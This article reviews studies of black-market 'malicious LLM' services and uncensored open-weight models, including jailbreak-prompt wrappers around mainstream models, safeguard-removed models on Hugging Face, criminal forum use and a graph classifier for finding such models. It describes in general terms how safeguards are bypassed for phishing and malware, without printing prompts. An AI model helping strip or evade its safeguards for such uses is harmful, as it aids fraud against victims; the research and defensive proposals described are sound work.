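Lin and colleagues also looked for signs that criminals had used the services' output. They collected 71 phishing emails and 36,343 phishing web pages that had appeared since November 2022, and measured how closely each resembled the material from their tests. They set 0.9 as the threshold for a probable match, on a scale where 1 means identical. The closest email scored 0.64 and the closest page 0.84. VirusTotal had no earlier record of any of the malware from the tests.

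The search's failure to find a match is weak evidence that criminals were not using the services. A language model seldom writes the same text twice, and a criminal impersonating a different company would get a different email. VirusTotal identifies a file by its hash, which changes if even one character does. The 71 emails are also a tiny sample of the phishing in circulation. The search could have found criminals who made almost exactly the same requests as the researchers. The paper therefore documents sellers, customers and payments, but no attack on a victim.

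### Wang's remarks and the press coverage

The press covered the study before it was presented at USENIX Security. Iyer (2024) described it in *Studying Black Market for Large Language Models*, published on the website Tech Policy Press in January, and the authors' repository also lists coverage by Le Monde and the Wall Street Journal in February.

Few public remarks by Wang and Liao from 2024 are on record, and most are Wang's. His best-known remarks are from a Fast Company article that September, excerpted in Slashdot's *The Underground World of Black-Market AI Chatbots is Thriving* (2024). Wang said it was a good time to study the services because "we don't want to wait until the big harm has already been done". He wanted researchers to get ahead of the attackers. In a Cryptopolitan article based on the same report and republished by Binance, Wang said that misuse of LLMs was unavoidable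 and that the industry needed strong safeguards. Zilong Lin, the study's lead author, added that most of the services on underground forums existed mainly to make money. Neither article quotes Liao.

Wang argued for early study on the assumption that the worst harm had yet to happen, which fits the test results. The paper's introduction is more alarming, stating that Mallas let people with limited technical skills produce complicated cyberattacks, raising the threat to "unprecedented levels". The team's tests do not support this, because none of the services produced a working exploit for the one real product targeted in the tests.

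Journalists often made the market sound larger than it was by presenting the public bots as underground products. Slashdot's excerpt says that more than 200 malicious LLMs were listed on underground marketplaces, and the article on Binance says the same of all 212, but only 14 were. OODA Loop's *Welcome to the Era of BadGPTs*, which summarizes the Wall Street Journal's report, places more than 200 hacking services on the dark web. Red Sky Alliance's *Demand for Malicious LLMs* also misdates the study's findings to 2024. The authors are partly to blame, because their abstract introduces "212 real-world Mallas" and then refers to "their proliferation in underground marketplaces".

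The paper found that 65% and 67% of the code from DarkGPT and EscapeGPT compiled, but the Binance article reports that they produced correct code nearly 75% of the time. The article also describes a market growing into a multimillion-dollar industry, though the study's only income estimate was the inflated $28,325 for WormGPT. Most of the Mallas were mainstream models with a jailbreak prompt, yet according to Slashdot's excerpt, criminals turn to illicit models because they rarely get around the safeguards of mainstream ones.

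The education company DeepLearning.AI gave a more accurate account in *AI's Criminal Underground Revealed*. It concluded that the services mostly did not work very well, but added that criminals who automate their attacks may not need a high success rate. This is a reasonable point about phishing, where sending another thousand emails costs little.

### Sceptical criminals

Security companies that read the forums in 2023 found less enthusiasm than the news about WormGPT suggested. The British company Sophos reported in *Cybercriminals can’t agree on GPTs* that many forum users doubted the value of the new tools. In *At the Moment, Adversaries are Skeptical of AI for Cybercrime* (2023), Sophos reported that criminals wrote essays on the ethics of AI and its effects on society, and that one who was eager to show off ChatGPT accidentally revealed a lot about his real identity.

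The security company Trend Micro reached a similar conclusion that year in *Hype vs. Reality*. Its researchers saw plenty of interest but no disruptive breakthrough, and suspected that some tools were simple wrappers around existing models, sold to cheat buyers. The Indiana team's purchases support this suspicion, since some sellers delivered nothing and others supplied little more than a jailbreak prompt.

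Studies of criminal forums may miss useful tools, because criminals who find one may not tell their competitors. Evil-GPT, WolfGPT, FreedomGPT and DarkGPT kept receiving good reviews, and three of the four were among the better services for code in the team's tests. Reviews on criminal forums can be fake, but these partly agree with the test results.

The sceptics were more accurate than the headlines about the products of 2023. Wang and his colleagues had a stronger case for expecting the trade to continue. In its 2024 update, *Surging Hype*, Trend Micro reported that WormGPT and DarkBERT were on sale again after their supposed closure. Shops offered three versions of WormGPT without explaining how they differed, and Trend Micro could not tell whether they were connected to the original. Forum users were also learning, and Sophos' later report, *AI in the underground*, described new channels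 devoted to AI where experienced users shared prompts and working methods.

### What the authors proposed

Lin and colleagues' first proposal was that AI companies use the malicious requests and 182 jailbreak prompts the team had published to update the filters that screen requests and answers, and to train their models to refuse them. They also wanted continuous monitoring of the underground market so that the filters keep up with new prompts. This would help most against sellers who reuse old jailbreaks, as EscapeGPT's seller seems to have done, but anyone who writes a new prompt gains at least a temporary advantage.

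The researchers also asked hosting sites and payment services to act. FlowGPT offered an uncensored model without clear rules for its use, and the payment services Sellix and BTCPay Server had supported the sellers' shops for months. The researchers reported the bots to FlowGPT in October 2023 and to Poe in November. In March 2024, 63 of the 73 bots on FlowGPT and 87 of the 125 on Poe were still available, and the researchers found no clear evidence that their reports had caused the removals. Andrew Hundt, a computing researcher at Carnegie Mellon University quoted in the Binance article, wanted laws requiring AI companies to guard against such misuse.

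Withdrawing a model had a larger effect. By March 2024 only four of the nine services still worked: CodeGPT, MakerGPT, XXXGPT and FreedomGPT. The five that had stopped working included the four best at writing code. Three of those four had depended on the retired Davinci models, and the website of the fourth, EscapeGPT, had shut down.

Finally, the authors proposed that AI companies offer models with strong safeguards by default and give only vetted organizations and research projects access to uncensored ones. A company can restrict access this way while the model stays on its own servers, as OpenAI's Davinci models did. This was no longer possible for the other two uncensored models in the study, Pygmalion-13B and Luna AI Llama2 Uncensored, because anyone could already download them from the model-sharing site Hugging Face.

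## Uncensored open-weight models and the criminal market, 2025 to 2026

By June 2024 Hugging Face hosted about 700,000 language models, many of them altered copies that users had uploaded. In their next study, Wang and Liao tried to find the uncensored ones and learn who was using them. In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) reported finding 11,598 uncensored models.

Many uploaders don't say on a model's web page whether it has any safety training. The pages often do name the older models and training data used to make the new one, so the researchers used this information to infer what was missing. Installing each model and asking it for something harmful would be slower than reading the pages. At the researchers' minimum estimate of ten minutes per installation, one machine would take 13 years to install 700,000 models.

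### How UFinder works

The team's program, UFinder, assumes that a model made from uncensored parts is probably uncensored too. The researchers' example is ToxicHermes-2.5-Mistral-7B. Its page doesn't mention safety, but it lists a training dataset known to contain harmful material, and its base model was also uncensored. When the researchers tested ToxicHermes, it answered 93% of their harmful requests. Its name is also a strong hint, so this model was not hard to identify as uncensored.

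To draw such conclusions automatically, the researchers built a graph whose nodes were 17,104 models and 1,309 datasets. An arrow runs from each node to anything people derived from it, for example by training a model further, merging two models or compressing one to run on a smaller computer. An embedding model turned the text of each page, including any stated ancestry, into a list of 4,096 numbers.

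The program also needed labelled examples to learn from, called seed labels. The researchers took 1,218 uncensored models from an online directory and from model pages tagged "uncensored". Two reviewers picked 1,218 censored models (the paper's word for models with safety training) from those published by companies and non-profit organizations. They also labelled 89 uncensored and 82 censored datasets.

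A graph attention network then learned to label the rest. It computes a new list of numbers for each node from the nodes around it:

h′ᵥ = Σᵤ αᵥᵤ W hᵤ

Here v is the node in question, and u runs over its neighbours in the graph. The list of numbers for a neighbour is hᵤ, and W is a table of weights that the network learns. The attention weight αᵥᵤ is the share of influence that neighbour u has on v, and the shares add up to 1. The network works them out in two steps:

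eᵥᵤ = aᵀ LeakyReLU(W [hᵥ ‖ hᵤ])

αᵥᵤ = exp(eᵥᵤ) / Σₖ exp(eᵥₖ)

The first line joins the two nodes' lists end to end and reduces them to a single relevance score, using W and a second set of learned weights, a. (The paper uses W in both places, although the two tables must differ in size.) LeakyReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and shrinks negative ones. The second line turns the scores into shares of influence. If ToxicHermes had only two neighbours, the dataset with a score of 2 and the older model with a score of 0, the dataset would get 88% and the older model 12%. A final small network converts h′ᵥ into probabilities for censored and uncensored, and UFinder picks the higher.

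### How accurate the labels are

UFinder had a precision and recall of about 98.9% each in five-fold cross-validation on the labelled models. Precision was 83% when searching the pages for words such as "uncensored", and 88% when another language model read each page.

But these were fairly easy cases. The uncensored seeds were models that somebody had openly called uncensored, while the censored ones came from organizations that described their safety training. A program that only distinguished hobbyists' pages from companies' pages would also score well. The test included few of the models UFinder was meant for, whose pages don't mention safety. The datasets added little, since precision for models was still 98.3% without them. Lin and colleagues did not try a similar classifier on the page text alone, so it is unclear how much the graph as a whole contributed.

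The researchers also ran 106 of the models and sent each one 55 harmful requests. On average, the 84 uncensored models answered 69% of them and the 22 censored models answered 23%. For malware requests, the figures were 89% and 30%. Two other language models rated the harmfulness of the answers from 1 to 5. The uncensored models averaged about 4.2, and the censored ones averaged less than 2.

The two groups clearly differ, but the introduction overstates the result by describing all 84 models as randomly sampled and confirmed uncensored. Only 48 came from the random draw, and the other 36 were apparently models from which those 48 had been made. The paper gives no threshold for calling a model "uncensored", and these models still refused nearly a third of the requests. An answer counted as compliant if it contained none of 227 stock refusal phrases. Unlike in 2023, the team did not compile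 the code or try it on a target, so the check measured how often the models complied more than how well they performed.

### What the 11,598 models are

Lin and colleagues say at one point that their finds came from more than 700,000 models, but UFinder examined only 17,104. Of these, 15,732 came from searching Hugging Face for 15 terms such as "uncensored" and "NSFW". Because most of the collection was selected this way, the finding that 68% of it was uncensored is unsurprising and can't be extended to the rest of the site.

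About three quarters of the models found, 8,647, are compressed copies of other models. Uploaders often publish one model at several levels of compression, so the number of distinct models is much smaller. The copies still matter to users with ordinary computers, and compression barely affected how often the models complied.

The download figures need the most caution. The most popular entry, with almost 20 million downloads, is Mistral-7B-v0.1, a general-purpose base model from the French company Mistral. It meets the paper's definition because it has no safety filter, but developers download it to build all sorts of products. Seven of the ten most downloaded entries are general-purpose models from Mistral or the research group EleutherAI. Those seven had about 73 million downloads, or 40% of the total implied by the paper's average.

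Most of the other models were not made for hacking either. Going by their makers' descriptions, 3,446 were for sexual or otherwise explicit role-play, 807 for unrestricted coding, and 413 for offensive cybersecurity. New uploads grew from 42 in April 2023 to 872 in March 2025.

### Who was using them

The researchers next looked for products built on these models. They started with 853 web applications from online directories, narrowed them to 188 that seemed to offer uncensored text, and identified the backend models of 65. Of those, 52 used at least one uncensored open-weight model. They found another 229 applications on GitHub, a site for sharing software.

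The phrase "hundreds of malicious applications" in the abstract is accurate only if all 281 count as malicious. The authors classified 57 as offering malicious services, 43 on the web and 14 on GitHub. Most of these were for erotic role-play or storytelling, both of which the authors treat as malicious, partly because 78% of the role-play sites had characters that could be used to simulate child sexual abuse. Only ten applications, all on the web, offered hacking help or malicious code.

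One role-play site, Muah.AI, had over 14,000 active users, with prices starting at $19.99 a month. It had renamed two open-weight models "LLMv1 (NSFW)" and "LLMv2 (NSFW)", but users' discussions revealed which models they were. Its more expensive memberships also included GPT-4. Of the 52 web applications, 71% offered censored or closed models alongside the uncensored ones.

On three underground forums, the team found 32 relevant listings. Twenty advertised applications, and in the other 12, experienced users explained how to run an uncensored model at home instead of paying for something like WormGPT. The sample is small, but it suggests that sellers could lose buyers who are able to follow this advice.

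Some of the paper's figures conflict. The introduction gives 543 backend models, while the detailed section gives 636. In the introduction, 173 of the models are uncensored, but in the detailed section 173 is the total number of distinct open-weight models, of which 98 are uncensored. The paper also repeats a report that EscapeGPT ran on GPT-J, citing the seller's forum thread. The team's 2024 study had traced the service to GPT-3.5, using stronger evidence than the seller's advertisement.

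### Recommendations and later work

Lin and colleagues want Hugging Face to look for uncensored models itself instead of waiting for users to report them. When the team collected its data, only 17% of the models carried the site's warning label for sensitive content. Acting on one site would not be enough, since a third of the models had already spread to five other hosting platforms. They also ask companies that rent out computing power or training tools to vet customers' training data. Finally, they propose filtering what models receive and produce, and passing laws on high-risk models in more countries.

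They call their count a lower bound because they searched only Hugging Face and because uploaders can hide or falsify a model's ancestry. That is reasonable for models without safeguards, but the count doesn't measure how many of those models criminals use.

In early 2026 Lin still listed the study only as a preprint in *Publications*. No later joint paper by Wang and Liao on AI-enabled crime appears there or on the publication list of Cui, their 2024 co-author. Wang and Liao wrote a paper with Cui on the web bots of LLM services and on robots.txt, the file in which a website's owner states which bots may visit. It won an award at a security conference in October 2025 but does not concern crime. Liao has also moved towards defence. In June 2026, according to the University of Illinois, she received a National Science Foundation award to study how LLMs could help security teams deceive attackers.

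### Branded chatbots in 2025 and 2026

Sellers have kept launching chatbots for criminals, and outsiders who examine them keep finding that they run on other companies' models. The security company Cato Networks traced one that appeared on the forum BreachForums in February 2025 to xAI's Grok, and another to a Mistral model, according to The Record's *Researchers say cybercriminals are using jailbroken AI tools from Mistral and xAI*. In August 2026 another company, ThreatDown, analysed the code of Kriminal, a subscription chatbot that anyone could find through Google. It also relied on Grok, according to SecureWorld's *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims* (2026).

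The best evidence about customers comes from a leak. The Russian security company Positive Technologies and ITMO University studied the source code of one "hacker AI" and found that it was an open Mistral model instructed to pose as an AI without limits. According to Kommersant's 1 December news report, *В даркнете продают обычные нейросети под видом «хакерского ИИ» за $60–700* (2026), more than 4,000 people had registered but only about 200 had paid. The advertised port scanning and viruses that change their own code did not exist, and the service mostly summarized public articles on cybersecurity. WormGPT's maker claimed a similar number of paying customers in 2023.

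Some products can do real work. Sophos found that Luciferus, sold by subscription on a hacking forum, could generate malware (Markovic, 2026, *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum as alternative to ChatGPT and Claude*). Several of the 2023 services could too.

Other security companies describe a busier trade. Trellix's *Weaponized AI* (2026) reports that criminals are now deploying AI tools as well as selling them. Resecurity saw growing use of DIG AI, a darknet chatbot it identified in September 2025, according to Help Net Security's *DIG AI* (2025). These companies sell protection against such threats, so they have an interest in making the threats sound serious. Sophos collected advertisements for AI-enabled malware in 2026 without checking the sellers' claims.

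### Mainstream models

The largest study of what forum users do with AI found that discussion of criminal chatbots like WormGPT had declined since early 2024. For *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) collected 97,895 underground forum threads from November 2022 to December 2025 that matched AI-related keywords. They used software to sort the threads by topic and read more than 3,000 closely. Users mostly talked about jailbreaking mainstream models instead. Few described any success with the criminal chatbots, and many of the posts about them were requests for free access.

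From late 2024, users also complained that jailbreaks had become hard to find and often stopped working within days. Hughes and colleagues took this as strong evidence that safeguards hinder beginners. People who could already program found chatbots useful, mainly for routine coding and often in their legitimate jobs. The researchers found more criminal use in schemes that were already automated, such as manipulating search rankings and running social media bots.

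Forum posts reveal little about organized gangs or government hackers, but interviews fill part of this gap. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), researchers interviewed 34 insiders from romance-baiting operations, where workers, many of them coerced, win victims' affection before taking their money. All 34 reported daily use of ChatGPT, and 30 said that operators were told to reach it through a VPN, which hides a user's location. Such gangs probably have little need for an uncensored model, because a request to translate or polish a friendly message looks innocent.

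Skilled attackers also use mainstream products. Hughes and colleagues cite a report in which Anthropic described cyber-espionage groups using coding assistants to run common hacking tools on a larger scale.

This evidence can't be used to estimate market shares. Mai (2026) points out in *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* that incident reports rarely specify which model the criminals used. UNICRI (2026), the United Nations' crime and justice research institute, states that AI has made cybercrime more successful and scalable than ever, but that claim doesn't show which tools are responsible. The evidence for everyday criminal use is strongest for mainstream models, especially in fraud. Branded chatbots have some buyers, but probably not many.

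### Open-weight models

Criminals also run open-weight models. Cisco Talos, a security research group, describes uncensored models popular with criminals and notes that the larger, better ones need more powerful computers. Hughes and colleagues found that forum users turned to offline models as jailbreaks failed, but judged those models slower and much less useful. The Italian security company Cyberoo found similar complaints on a forum, where users reported code that called functions that did not exist or failed to compile.

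Those judgements may not hold for the models of 2026. Positive Technologies and ITMO estimated that open-weight models match closed ones on cyber tasks after five to 13 months, according to Kommersant. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, produced working exploits for known browser flaws in 12% of attempts. In separate tests, a version without its safeguards complied with every harmful request. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes both results. In the Indiana team's 2023 test, none of the 22 programs that compiled worked against VICIdial. That test and Anthropic's exploit test used different targets and methods, so comparing them doesn't measure the rate of progress, but Anthropic's result suggests that open-weight models can now write working exploits.

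Hugging Face has acted on few of the altered models. Stokel-Walker reports that in July 2026 it hosted more than 6,500 models tagged as having had their safeguards removed. This number can't be compared with Lin and colleagues' 11,598, which included models without such tags. In October the site removed a version of GLM-5.3 that its uploader had marketed for offensive hacking, but similar models stayed up. By 11 November the same uploader was advertising an "unrestricted" version of another model, Kimi K3.1. Hugging Face's policy forbids models designed to write malicious code, but it's debatable whether that rule covers unrestricted models. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops a tool for removing safeguards, says the process only turns a model into "an answering machine". Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, sees obvious risks in distributing such models freely.
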